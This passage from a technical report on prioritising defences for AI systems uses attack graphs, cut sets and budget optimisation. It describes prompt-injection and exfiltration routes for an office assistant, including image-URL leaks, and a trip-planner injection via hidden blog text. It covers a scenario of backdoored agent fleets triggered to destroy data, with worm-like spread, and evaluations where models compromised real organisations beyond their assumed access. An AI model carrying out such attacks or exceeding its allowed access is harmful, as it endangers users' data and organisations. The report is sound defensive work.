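The published models can't yet compare an AI developer's own safeguards because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. Murray and colleagues left out the chance that a safeguard stops an attacker because determined attackers can usually find a jailbreak. They suggest adding that chance later as another multiplier. A developer could then estimate the value of fixing a jailbreak from how much the fix lowers attackers' chance of access and how much harm that access adds.

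Dependence between steps is a harder problem. The models account for some of it by making each estimate conditional on the success of the previous step and on the AI system's benchmark level. The methodology also allows a shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, to influence several steps. But it doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers.

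Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and conclude that most current models treat their quantities as independent with little justification. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. If two steps of an attack each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if the same well-equipped half of attackers succeed at both. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

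The experts were more hopeful about using the models to set priorities. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank three possible fixes in the same order, and Jackson and colleagues think that rough or directional estimates may be enough for this. The companion study likewise advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers but says they are useful for ranking risks. The two papers aren't independent, because Malcolm Murray and two of his co-authors on that study also helped write the workshop report.

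Agreement between models is also less reassuring if they share an assumption. For example, models that treat safeguards as independent would all rank a second filter that misses 10% above one that misses 20%. That ranking could be wrong if the filter already in place also misses half of what the 10% filter misses.

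## Which fixes together break every attack chain?

A team using severity scores or marginal risk reductions evaluates fixes one at a time. But an attacker needs a complete route to the salary files, so the team can also look for a set of fixes that together block every route. The team first needs a map of those routes.

### Building and reading an attack graph

An attack graph is a diagram of all the modelled attack paths, with arrows showing which steps depend on which. Security testers used to draw these graphs by hand. In *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) considered this impractical beyond about a hundred nodes and used software to build them instead.

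The analyst first describes the system as a list of facts, such as which services each machine runs, which machines can reach each other and what access the intruder has. The analyst then lists the preconditions and effects of each possible attack step, and states what must never happen, such as an intruder gaining full control of the database machine. A model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a stated rule, then finds every situation from which the intruder can still reach the forbidden one. These situations are the nodes of the graph, and the attack steps are the arrows between them. Any route from the start to the forbidden situation is an attack.

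Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, work through a network of two machines behind a firewall. The intruder wants full control of the second machine, which runs a database, and has four kinds of attack step:

- overflow a buffer in a machine's remote-login service, which gives full control of that machine at once;
- plant a file that makes a machine trust outsiders;
- log in through that trust as an ordinary user;
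- exploit a local flaw to turn an ordinary account into full control.

One of the intruder's four possible steps is a buffer overflow in the login service. The database machine doesn't run that service, so the intruder needs all three of the other steps to take over the machine, and removing any one of them blocks every attack in the graph. A severity ranking would probably put the buffer overflow first, but if the team patches only that, the intruder can still succeed, although the network's intrusion detector will now detect the attack.

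Jha and colleagues then added two more machines, four more kinds of attack step, and several vulnerabilities and firewall options. The graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows, which is too large for anyone to pick fixes by eye.

### The smallest set that blocks everything

Finding the smallest set of fixes that breaks every attack chain is much harder than checking whether a proposed set does. To check a set, a program deletes the arrows that the fixes remove and looks for a remaining route, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

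If the team ignores the order of the steps, each attack path is a set of steps, and a blocking set must contain at least one step from every path. Mathematicians call this a hitting set. Jha and colleagues prove that finding the smallest blocking set in an attack graph is equivalent to finding a minimum hitting set. Sheyner and colleagues had proved in an earlier paper that the attack-graph problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

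The problem is hard because the same step can appear in many places in an attack graph. If each fix removed only one arrow, this would be the ordinary minimum-cut problem, which computers solve quickly even on very large graphs. But one patch may remove hundreds of arrows at once, and the best choice depends on how those groups of arrows overlap.

Jha and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm, which gives a good answer quickly but not always the best one:

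1. For each step, count the unblocked paths that include it.
2. Choose the step with the highest count.
3. Cross off every path that includes this step.
4. Repeat until no path is left.

In the office assistant, reading confidential files (R) and sending data out (E) each lie on two of the three attack paths, and every other step lies on one. The algorithm first chooses R or E, which leaves only the console path. It then chooses credential theft (C) or bulk export (L) to break that path. Two steps is the minimum because no single step lies on all three paths.

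The algorithm can also choose too many steps. Suppose there are six paths, with step A on paths 1, 2 and 3, step B on paths 4, 5 and 6, and step X on paths 1, 2, 4 and 5. The algorithm takes X first because it is on the most paths, but it still needs both A and B. A final check for unnecessary steps would remove X in this case, but it doesn't always find the smallest set.

The algorithm never chooses more than H(d) times as many steps as necessary, where d is the largest number of paths through any one step and

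H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d.

For the office assistant, d is 2 and H(d) is 1.5. If one step lies on a million paths, H(d) is about 14.4, which is too weak a guarantee to be much use for planning. Large values of d are common, since twenty optional steps alone can produce about a million paths.

None of this matters when the list of fixes is short. The office assistant's five possible fixes give 32 combinations. Twenty fixes give about a million, which a computer can still check one by one unless the graph is huge.

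### From attack steps to things a team can change

A team can remove attack steps only through measures such as installing a patch, closing a port or taking away a permission, and one measure may remove several steps. Jha and colleagues allow for this by listing the steps that each available measure removes. They first find a small set of steps that blocks every path, and then a small set of measures that removes those steps, which is another hitting-set problem. This two-stage method can miss the smallest set of measures. The smallest set of steps might contain two that need a measure each, even though a single measure would remove a different set of three steps that also blocks every path.

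In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (2003), Noel, Jajodia and colleagues instead searched among the system's initial conditions, the facts that hold before the attack begins. They assigned each change a cost and looked for the set of changes that protects the resource at the lowest total cost. Working with conditions removes redundant fixes. If two attack steps depend on the same open port, a list of steps to block may include both, while a list of conditions includes the port once. Wang, Noel and Jajodia (2006) add that such a plan is easier to enforce because a team can disable each initial condition independently. A defender can't disable most later steps separately, because they depend on what the attacker has already done.

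The calculation uses ordinary logic. Islam, in *A Heuristic Approach to Network Hardening Using Attack Graphs*, explains that existing methods write out the opposite of the attacker's goal in terms of the initial conditions. For the office assistant, this is

Safe = ((not F and not K) or not R or not E) and (not C or not L),

where F is a planted email getting past the filter and K is an instruction planted in the knowledge base. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms, and each term is a set of steps to block:

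{R, C}, {R, L}, {E, C}, {E, L}, {F, K, C} and {F, K, L}.

The team then adds up the engineering time each set requires and chooses the set with the lowest total. Noel, Jajodia and colleagues patented this kind of procedure in *Minimum-cost network hardening* (2009). The number of sets can grow very quickly. A system with ten separate attack paths of two steps each has 2^10 = 1,024 of them.

### Two meanings of "cut set"

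The six sets are the office assistant's minimal cut sets. Each one blocks every modelled attack path, and skipping any of its steps would leave at least one path open.

Reliability textbooks use the same name for almost the opposite thing. In a fault tree, a minimal cut set is a smallest set of failures that is enough to cause the accident. This report calls such sets minimal failure combinations, and for the office assistant they are {F, R, E}, {K, R, E} and {C, L}. The name fits both uses because engineers picture failures cutting the connections that keep a plant working, while security teams want to cut the attacker's connections.

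Either list is enough to work out the other, because each minimal cut set is a smallest set that shares a step with every failure combination, and the reverse is also true. But a team that takes its list from fault-tree software needs to know which kind it has. If the team sees {C, L} under the heading "minimal cut sets" and blocks both steps, it closes the console route twice and leaves a 0.432 chance of a leak through the assistant.

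### What the cheapest cut leaves behind

The team has no fix for bulk export from the console (L), which rules out the three cut sets containing it. The other three all include hardware keys for operators.

| Cut set | Fixes | Engineer-weeks | Chance of a leak if the fixes were complete | Chance of a leak with the actual fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {R, C} | File separation, hardware keys | 5 | 0 | 0.219 |
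| {F, K, C} | Email filter, knowledge-base checks, hardware keys | 6 | 0 | 0.089 |
| {E, C} | Allow-list, hardware keys | 7 | 0 | 0.052 |

File separation and hardware keys take the least engineering time of the three combinations, and would be the best choice if every fix were complete, because all three would then be equally safe. But file separation only halves the chance that the assistant can read confidential files. The chance of a leak would still be 0.219, more than four times as high as with the allow-list and hardware keys, which take two weeks longer.

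A set of fixes that isn't a cut can leave a lower chance of a leak than one that is. The allow-list alone takes six weeks and leaves a 0.086 chance, although it does nothing about the console. The email filter, knowledge-base checks and hardware keys together also take six weeks and affect every path, but leave a 0.089 chance.

Knowing the cuts is still useful when fixes are partial. If a set of fixes misses a path completely, the risk can't fall below the chance of that path. Without hardware keys, the office assistant's team could work on the assistant for a year and the chance of a leak would still be at least 0.04.

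### Partial controls as longer paths

One way to include partial controls in the graph is to stop treating a fix as all or nothing and give each step a length:

length of a step = −ln(chance that the step succeeds)

A step that always succeeds has length 0, and an impossible step has infinite length. A partial control makes a step longer without removing it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps, and the most likely path is the shortest one. Algorithms that plan driving routes can find it quickly, even in a large graph.

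| Step | Chance now | Length now | Length added by the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: planted email passes the filter | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| K: instruction planted in the knowledge base | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| R: assistant can read confidential files | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| E: assistant can send data out | 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| C: operator's credential stolen | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.30 |
| L: nothing blocks bulk export | 0.8 | 0.22 | – |

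The email path has a length of 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02, which corresponds to a chance of 0.36. The knowledge-base path has a length of 1.94 and the console path 3.22. A team following this method would choose the fixes that make the shortest path as long as possible. File separation and hardware keys raise the shortest length to 1.71, the three-fix cut raises it to 2.63, and the allow-list and hardware keys raise it to 3.22. These lengths rank the three cuts in the same order as the full calculation did.

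The method measures only the likeliest path, so it can't replace the full calculation. Once the team has built the allow-list, the email path and the console path are equally long, at 3.22. Adding hardware keys then reduces the chance of a leak from 0.086 to 0.052, but the method doesn't show this benefit, because the keys lengthen the console path but not the email path, and the shortest path stays at 3.22.

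Jha and colleagues use a related method that also works when some probabilities are missing. They average over the outcomes when the probabilities are known, and assume the outcome that is best for the intruder when the intruder has a choice or the probabilities are unknown. With invented probabilities for their two-machine network, the intruder had a 0.2 chance of taking over the database machine undetected. An additional monitor on the traffic between the two machines reduced this to 0.025, while one on the database machine reduced it only to 0.16. Wang, Islam and colleagues later developed a probabilistic measure of network security, also based on attack graphs.

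### Attack graphs for AI agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts attack graphs to applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another. It extends MulVAL, a tool that builds attack graphs from logical rules. The analyst enters facts about each agent, such as which language model it uses, which agents it communicates with, whether it can reach the internet and which guardrails it lacks. The rules define which combinations of facts let an attacker take the next step.

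One of the two test applications is a trip planner with three agents. The first extracts the destination and dates from a traveller's request, the second researches the destination online, and the third writes the itinerary. In the test attack, an attacker adds an instruction to the request, telling the agents to prefer a particular travel blog. Hidden text in the blog recommends a dangerous location as a restaurant, and the third agent puts that location in the itinerary.

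This attack is a single chain, so blocking any one step would stop it. In practice, some steps can't be blocked, because a research agent needs internet access to do its job. The obvious step to block is the first, where the first agent fails to check its input for planted instructions. ATAG's rule for this step applies only when the agent has no input check, so adding one removes the whole attack from the graph. A real check would miss some planted instructions, so the graph would show the attack as fully blocked when it is only partly blocked.

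ATAG also scores each path by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and where several rules lead to the same point it keeps the highest score. Like a shortest-path search, this works for a simple chain, but it can go badly wrong when a step needs several earlier ones that all depend on the same event. In the second application, an automatic email responder, the rule for leaking data requires a successful prompt injection and two later results that depend on that injection. When the rules are traced back, the injection's probability enters the product four times. If the injection worked half the time and everything else always worked, the true probability of a leak would be 0.5, but the score would be 0.5^4 = 0.0625. A team that ranked paths by this score would put the attacks with the most shared dependencies too low.

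Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. This is a weak test because they wrote the rules for those same attacks, but it does show that the notation can describe attacks on AI agents. The tool's database of language-model weaknesses had only 44 records at the time, and the researchers left automatic suggestions for fixes and tests on larger systems to future work.

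### Cutting an attack on a whole fleet

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies cut sets to a much larger harm, in which many AI agents carry the same hidden instruction and a later message triggers them all to destroy data. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* command that turns a trusted army against the people it served.

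The harm requires six conditions, however the attack spreads:

- the agents contain a hidden harmful rule;
- the rule survives until the attacker needs it;
- something triggers it;
- the agents have the authority to act;
- important data is within their reach;
- containment and recovery fail.

The attack also has to reach a large number of agents, which can happen in three ways. An attacker can put the rule into a model or add-on before its release and later broadcast a trigger. An attacker can plant the rule in agents' shared memory after release and then broadcast a trigger. Or infected agents can pass the attack on to other agents, as a computer worm does. In logical form,

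Harm = all six conditions and ((tampered release and broadcast) or (planted memory and broadcast) or agent-to-agent spread).

Matsuoka derives three kinds of minimal cut set from this formula.

| What the defender blocks | Number of cut sets | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six conditions | 6 | Every route needs all six |
| Broadcast and agent-to-agent spread | 1 | Two routes need a broadcast, and the third is agent-to-agent spread |
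| Tampered releases, planted memory and agent-to-agent spread | 1 | This closes each route separately |

Scanning models before release is not enough to break every attack chain, because an attacker can still plant the rule in memory later. Blocking broadcasts is not enough either, because agents can still infect each other.

Matsuoka stresses that a defender can't enforce every mathematical cut equally well. Denying agents permission to delete data is easier to enforce than making sure that no agent contains a hidden rule, though the two cuts are equally good in theory. Finding a hidden rule means searching a model's weights and memory for something designed to look harmless. He cites a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 deliberately poisoned models, a good result for a partial control but one that would leave gaps in a cut. Whether an agent may delete a particular backup is much simpler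 to check, and software outside the agent can do so the same way every time. That works only if every possible action passes through the same check. A permission rule written into the agent's instructions doesn't count, because whoever controls the agent can make it ignore the rule.

In the AgentWorm study, which he cites, a single message could spread from agent to agent and survive restarts. Running the agents in a sandbox, an external barrier that limits their access to the computer, stopped the full chain of infection every time. A written warning to the agents only reduced the attack's success rate from 0.65 to 0.37. Yet none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

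Partial controls can still stop an attack that has to spread. Matsuoka gives an example with two types of agent and invented numbers. Each infected agent of the first type infects on average 0.75 others of its own type and 0.40 of the second type. Each agent of the second type infects 0.45 of its own type and 0.55 of the first. Within either type alone, the infection would die out. But it can also pass from one type to the other and back, and it keeps growing when

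0.40 × 0.55 > (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45).

The left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375, so the infection grows. If a filter stopped 40% of infections from the second type to the first, 0.55 would fall to 0.33 and the left side would fall to 0.132, below the right side, so the outbreak would die out. A filter that misses most attacks can therefore prevent large-scale spread, although it would be a poor defence for any one agent.

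The choice of harm also affects what counts as a cut. Reliable offline backups prevent permanent loss across a fleet, so they are a complete cut for Matsuoka's scenario. They don't stop one agent from deleting one team's files, and they don't help with the office assistant's problem, because backups can't restore the secrecy of a leaked document. Matsuoka found no public record of the full scenario happening as of 5 August 2026. However, in July 2025, an official release of Amazon's coding assistant included a destructive instruction that an attacker had inserted, but a syntax error prevented it from running.

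### Cuts in large company networks

Attack graphs have had much more practical use in managing Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to control who can access what. These graphs show accounts, computers and groups as nodes, and permissions and logged-in sessions as arrows. The tool BloodHound can draw one from a company's records. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) cites a remark by John Lambert of Microsoft that defenders think in lists while attackers think in graphs.

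Getting permission to make a cut in these graphs is often harder than finding one, because an arrow that looks like a mistake may be one somebody needs for their job. Ngo therefore designed a system that shows an administrator one attack path at a time. The administrator chooses one arrow on the path to remove, and the process repeats until no path is left.

One of Ngo's tests used a real organisation's network, with 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 arrows. The smallest cut contained eight arrows. With a limit of 30 questions, Ngo's six methods for choosing the next path all needed almost the same number of questions, between 18.5 and 18.8 on average. Each question removes one arrow, and the process removed more than twice the minimum because the administrator's preferred arrow often wasn't part of the smallest cut. Still, fewer than 20 decisions is manageable for a network of that size, and most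 paths shown were only about three arrows long.

Ngo simulated these administrators by scoring each arrow for how removable it was and choosing among the arrows at random, in proportion to their scores. The organisation's rules about privileged accounts were also confidential, so he had to guess which accounts mattered most.

Ngo compared this approach with an earlier one that asks the administrator about one arrow at a time and allows a refusal. On three artificial networks of about 10,000 nodes, with a limit of ten questions, his system cut off the attacker in 459, 504 and 487 of 512 trials. The earlier system did so in 144, 96 and 96. Much of this gap comes from the rules of the test, since the administrator in Ngo's system has to remove something each time, while the one in the earlier system can keep refusing. His guarantee of an eventual cut therefore assumes that every path contains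 at least one arrow the company does not need. Ngo acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that this is sometimes false, and suggests placing decoys on the remaining paths to catch intruders.

The office assistant's team would face the same problem. Removing the assistant's ability to send messages would cut nearly all the attack routes through it, but employees want the assistant partly because it sends messages. The allow-list is a compromise, and how well it works depends on how many addresses people ask to add.

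### Paths that nobody modelled

The main objection to path-breaking is that a cut blocks only the paths in the model. Jha and colleagues call their graphs "exhaustive", by which they mean that a graph contains every attack possible under the facts and rules the analyst supplied, so the graph can omit a path entirely if a fact is missing.

This has already happened in tests of AI systems. Matsuoka describes cybersecurity evaluations by Anthropic in which the models were told they had no internet access. They did have access, and they compromised three real organisations. One model published a software package that ran on 15 real systems. An attack graph based on the written description of the test would have shown no path to any of these organisations or systems.

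A missing path can also change which cut is best. Suppose the office assistant can display images from the web. An attacker could tell it to load an image whose web address contains the stolen data. This would send the data to the attacker's server, and the allow-list wouldn't stop it because it checks only messages. If this attack works 30% of the time, the chance that data gets out with the allow-list in place is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37, instead of 0.1.

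| Cut set | Chance of a leak in the original model | With the image route | With an extra way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list, hardware keys | 0.052 | 0.181 | 0.061 |
| Email filter, knowledge-base checks, hardware keys | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.278 |

The image route more than triples the risk left by the allow-list but barely affects the three-fix cut, because that cut stops planted instructions before they reach the assistant. The last column assumes a different oversight, such as calendar invitations that carry planted instructions past both entry controls 30% of the time. In that case, the allow-list still works well but the three-fix cut fails. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the team is more likely to have missed a way in or a way out.

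Defenders can reduce the problem without finding every path by putting a control at a step that even unknown paths would need. Both the image trick and the calendar invitation require the assistant to read the salary files, so complete file separation would stop both. The partial version on offer would only halve the risk from each, which may be a reason to improve it. Defenders can also block each path more than once, so that one overlooked way around a control doesn't undo the defence. Matsuoka's example of a well-protected fleet blocks every path at two or more points.

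Testing can reveal some of the missing paths. Matsuoka proposes building systems with one supposedly absolute barrier, such as having no route to the internet, and letting capable AI models try to get around it. Nobody has yet reported results from such tests of his cut sets. A successful attempt would give the team a new path to add to the graph. A failed attempt would prove little unless the attackers were skilled and had plenty of time.

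The graph also needs regular updates. In Active Directory, an administrator who logs in to an ordinary computer can leave credentials in its memory and create a new path to the most privileged accounts, so a cut calculated in the morning may no longer block every path by the afternoon. Giving an AI assistant a new tool has a similar effect, and teams add tools often.

Ranked lists have the same problems. The marginal risk reductions for the office assistant came from the same three paths, so they would also be wrong if a fourth existed. The main danger with a cut is that people may misread it, because "every path blocked" is easier to mistake for a guarantee than a residual risk of 0.052.

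## How should cost change the order?

The allow-list removes more risk than any other fix to the office assistant, but it takes six engineer-weeks, so a team with less time can't build it. The cost rule accounts for this by calculating each fix's return, which is its marginal risk reduction divided by the engineer-weeks it takes.

| Fix | Reduction | Engineer-weeks | Reduction per engineer-week |
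|---|---|---|---|
| Better email filter | 0.221 | 3 | 0.074 |
| Allow-list for outbound messages | 0.369 | 6 | 0.061 |
| File separation | 0.207 | 4 | 0.052 |
| Knowledge-base checks | 0.062 | 2 | 0.031 |
| Hardware keys | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |

The email filter moves ahead of the allow-list because it achieves three-fifths as much in half the time. Hardware keys stay last even though they take only a week.

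Economists call this kind of measure a benefit–cost ratio. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013) recommends it for choosing conservation projects on a limited budget, and criticizes the many formulas in use that subtract the cost instead of dividing by it, or leave it out.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the team has seven engineer-weeks. It can't just work down the table, because the allow-list no longer fits once the filter has used three of those weeks. This is a knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to find the most valuable set that fits under a weight limit.

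| Method | Fixes chosen | Weeks used | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank once by return, skip what doesn't fit | Email filter, file separation | 7 | 0.137 |
| Recalculate the returns after each fix | Email filter, knowledge-base checks, hardware keys | 6 | 0.089 |
| Compare every possible set | Allow-list, hardware keys | 7 | 0.052 |

The second method does better than the first because, once the filter is in place, the return on knowledge-base checks rises from 0.031 to 0.056 per week, while the return on file separation falls from 0.052 to 0.024. But both methods start with the filter, which leaves too little engineering time for the allow-list.

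Security planners already use the knapsack formulation. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns each possible mitigation a cost and a value, and picks the set with the highest total value that fits into one work cycle. A solver of this kind is guaranteed to find the best set only if fixes don't affect each other, and it would give the office assistant's team a poor answer. It would choose the filter and file separation, whose separate reductions add up to 0.429, over the allow-list and hardware keys, whose reductions add up to 0.389. But the filter and file separation together remove only 0.318.

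Interactions between fixes matter even when every fix costs the same. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) gives an example of a small attack graph with four controls, whose effectiveness values are 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The defender has the budget for any two. The best pair is the 0.4 control and one of the 0.1 controls, which leaves out the strongest control.

*Optimal allocation of limited resources among discrete risk-reduction options* (Todinov, 2014) makes the same objection to the standard knapsack method and adds that the method treats unspent money as worthless. The paper supports this with an example that has four options and a budget of $30 million.

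| Option | Risk removed ($ million) | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 10 |
| B | 20.9 | 7 |
| C | 26 | 14 |
| D | 28 | 16 |

Ranking by return selects A and B, which remove $53.9 million of risk for $17 million. A correct knapsack solver would choose A and D, which remove $7.1 million more for another $9 million. Todinov mistakenly says the knapsack method would select C and D, which remove only $0.1 million more than A and B for another $13 million. Todinov's advice to leave the rest of the budget unspent therefore still holds if the money is just as useful elsewhere, but by a much smaller margin than the paper claims. An engineering team faces the same choice when deciding whether its last few weeks would be better spent on another system.

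### When is the simple rule good enough?

Ranking fixes by benefit divided by cost works well when there are many small fixes that don't affect each other. If a team could complete any fraction of such a fix and get the same fraction of its benefit, working down this ranking would be optimal. If each fix must be completed in full, the result can fall short of the best set by at most the benefit of the first fix that doesn't fit in the available time. That loss is trivial with 50 small fixes, but it can be most of the benefit with five fixes if one of them is the allow-list.

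Many organisations rank risks by formulas such as probability × impact and spend their budget on the largest. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) tested this approach in simulations, where it removed as little as 60% of the risk that the best allocation would have removed for the same money. A large risk may be very expensive to reduce, and the formulas don't include that cost. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100% of the maximum possible reduction, except with the smallest budgets, which paid for very few fixes. The test was favourable to all of these rules because the fixes didn't interact.

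Starting with the fix that removes the most risk per week can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose a team has ten weeks and can choose between a one-week fix that removes 0.020 of risk and a ten-week fix that removes 0.190. Under this rule, the team makes the small fix first, because it removes 0.020 per week against 0.019 for the large one. The nine weeks left are too few for the large fix, so the team gets about a tenth of the risk reduction it could have had.

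A standard repair is to compare the list's choice with the best single fix that fits the budget and take the better of the two. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (2026) proves that this always achieves at least about 42.9% of the best possible value, and that this method can't guarantee more. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes a more thorough repair, which restarts the list from every set of up to three fixes that fits the budget and keeps the best result. This raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

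Both guarantees assume diminishing returns, meaning that a fix never becomes more valuable because of other fixes. This assumption fails for the office assistant, because the filter makes the knowledge-base checks more valuable. The first repair still helps. With seven weeks, the allow-list alone leaves a 0.086 chance of a leak, slightly lower than the chance left by the three fixes on the recalculated list. If the team then spends its last week on hardware keys, it has the best set of fixes.

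The guarantees also apply to the risk removed rather than the risk that remains, which can make a poor choice look acceptable. With nine weeks, the recalculated list removes 89% as much risk as the best set but leaves twice as much (0.089 against 0.045). The list gives the best set for any budget up to five weeks and from twelve weeks upwards. In between, the small fixes it selects leave too little time for the allow-list.

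Ignoring cost would have worked better here. If the team always makes the fix with the largest remaining reduction among those that fit in the time left, it finds the best set for every whole number of weeks from one to 16. This is luck, because if the allow-list took twelve weeks instead of six, a team with twelve weeks would spend them all on it and leave a 0.086 chance of a leak. The other four fixes together take only ten weeks and would leave a 0.046 chance.

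#### An order or a set?

The case for dividing risk reduction by engineering time is stronger if the team plans to make all the fixes eventually and only has to decide the order. Suppose one engineer makes the five fixes in turn over 16 weeks, and the attack campaign is equally likely to come in any of those weeks. If the engineer recalculates the returns after each fix, the order is filter, knowledge-base checks, hardware keys, allow-list and file separation, and the average chance of a leak over the 16 weeks is 0.159. Starting with the allow-list, which ranks first by reduction alone, raises the average to 0.192 because the assistant has no new protection for the first six weeks.

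A team that will have to stop early should choose its fixes as a set, and it needs to know its budget before it starts. The best set for five weeks is the filter and the knowledge-base checks, but the best set for seven is the allow-list and hardware keys. If a manager grants five weeks and later adds two, the team can only add hardware keys to the first set, which leaves the chance of a leak at 0.089.

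Ranked lists also ignore correlations between uncertain benefits, as Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* Suppose three equally good fixes each have an even chance of achieving nothing, and two of them depend on the same untested detector. If the team makes those two, there is a 50% chance that neither works. If it makes one of them and the third fix, the chance falls to 25%. The expected benefit is the same, but scoring each fix separately can't show the difference in risk. Cox recommends choosing fixes as investors choose a portfolio.

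### Showing the whole trade-off

Sometimes the budget is negotiable, and a manager wants to see what each extra week would achieve. *Optimal Security Hardening Using Multi-objective Optimization on Attack Tree Models of Networks* (Dewri, Poolsappasit and colleagues, 2007) calculated this trade-off for an invented network of four machines with 19 possible controls, which give about half a million combinations. Unlike the search for the cheapest cut set, its method allowed solutions that left some paths open.

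One study first combined cost and remaining damage into a single weighted sum. Equal weights did not give a balanced solution, and the results were very sensitive to the weights. The study then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate sets of controls and discards any set that another beats. The remaining sets form a Pareto front, meaning that no alternative is better than any of them on one measure without being worse on the other.

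Most of these solutions turned out to be fragile. Apart from doing nothing, none of them kept the damage from rising if a single control failed. Dewri and colleagues therefore ran another search for sets that could survive any one failure:

| Cost of the controls | Remaining damage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58.8 |
| 4 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 22.8 |
| 12 | 13.5 |
| 21 | 10.5 |
| 26 | 0 |

Both columns use relative scores. Spending the first four units of cost removes 9.3 units of damage, but spending the next four removes 26.7. A manager who judged the programme by its first step would stop just before the step that removes the most damage for its cost. The set that costs 8 both disables and patches the same vulnerable program on the data server, so that one measure still works if the other fails. Dewri and colleagues favour the set that costs 12.

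A curve like this shows what each budget can achieve, but not where to start. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) runs its search many times and gives priority to the measures that appear most often in the results. The office assistant's team could do something similar by finding the best set of fixes for every budget from one to 16 weeks. Hardware keys are in 12 of the 16 best sets, the allow-list in 11, the filter in 10, knowledge-base checks in eight and file separation in one. Hardware keys have the lowest return in the original table, but they are usually worth adding because they take little engineering time and protect a route that no other fix covers.

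### A healthcare assistant with four cost levels

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, consider cost at the design stage of an AI system. Their example is an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up health records and calls outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases. An orchestrator program assigns tasks and passes information between the parts.

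The study considers three attacker goals: interfering with medical care, leaking health records and blocking access to them. Each has its own attack–defence tree, a diagram with the goal at the root, the ways of reaching it as branches, and defences attached to the steps they make harder. An attack has two stages, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call the preconditions and the execution. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, perhaps by hijacking a clinician's computer or stealing an access key, and then sends the harmful instruction.

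Every step gets a CVSS exploitability score. A system that doesn't exist yet has no CVE entries of its own, so the researchers borrow the scores of similar published flaws. They combine them with two rules:

- If the attacker can choose between several steps, the highest score counts, because the attacker will take the easiest.
- If the attacker needs all of the steps, the lowest score counts, because the hardest one sets the difficulty.

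For prompt injection, the five ways of reaching the model score between 2.07 and 3.89, and the first stage takes the highest score, 3.89. The second stage also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. The researchers then add 3.60 for the harm at the goal, which is the root of the tree, and round up to 7.5. Counting harm only once, at the goal, is sensible because the same stolen login can lead to a leak or to a dangerous prescription.

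Before any fixes, the scores barely distinguish between the attacks:

| Attacker's goal | Branches | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical care | 5 | Four at 7.5, one at 5.9 |
| Leak health records | 3 | All at 7.5 |
| Block access to records | 7 | Six at 7.5, one at 6.5 |

Thirteen of the 15 branches have the same score. Nagaraja and Bahsi accept this and argue that the useful information is how the score changes when a team adds controls.

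The paper rates each control's cost from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, infrastructure, running costs and disruption to users. A small configuration change by one engineer is level 1, and an organisation-wide programme is level 4. The paper compares four portfolios but gives results for only two branches, prompt injection and errors in the orchestrator. Both belong to the first goal, so there are no portfolio results for leaked or blocked records.

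| Portfolio | Prompt injection | Cost levels | Orchestrator errors | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixes | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Main preconditions only | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Guardrails on execution only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Preconditions and guardrails | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

Closing one entry point achieves little while others stay open. For prompt injection, closing all of them works better than guardrails alone, but guardrails are the practical choice for a team that can't change the surrounding platform. For orchestrator errors, closing all entry points and adding guardrails score the same, and some guardrails take less engineering time. Using both approaches is never more effective than using the better one alone.

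Teams can't calculate value for money from the cost column. In the prompt-injection branch, hardening one precondition is rated "3" for cost and hardening all five is rated "2–3", although the second portfolio contains the first one's control and five others. The ranges cover the levels of the individual controls, not the portfolio's total. Because the levels are only a ranking, a team can't add them up or divide by them, and the study's question about which combination gives the largest reduction per unit of cost remains unanswered.

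#### Can a control be a change in a CVSS metric?

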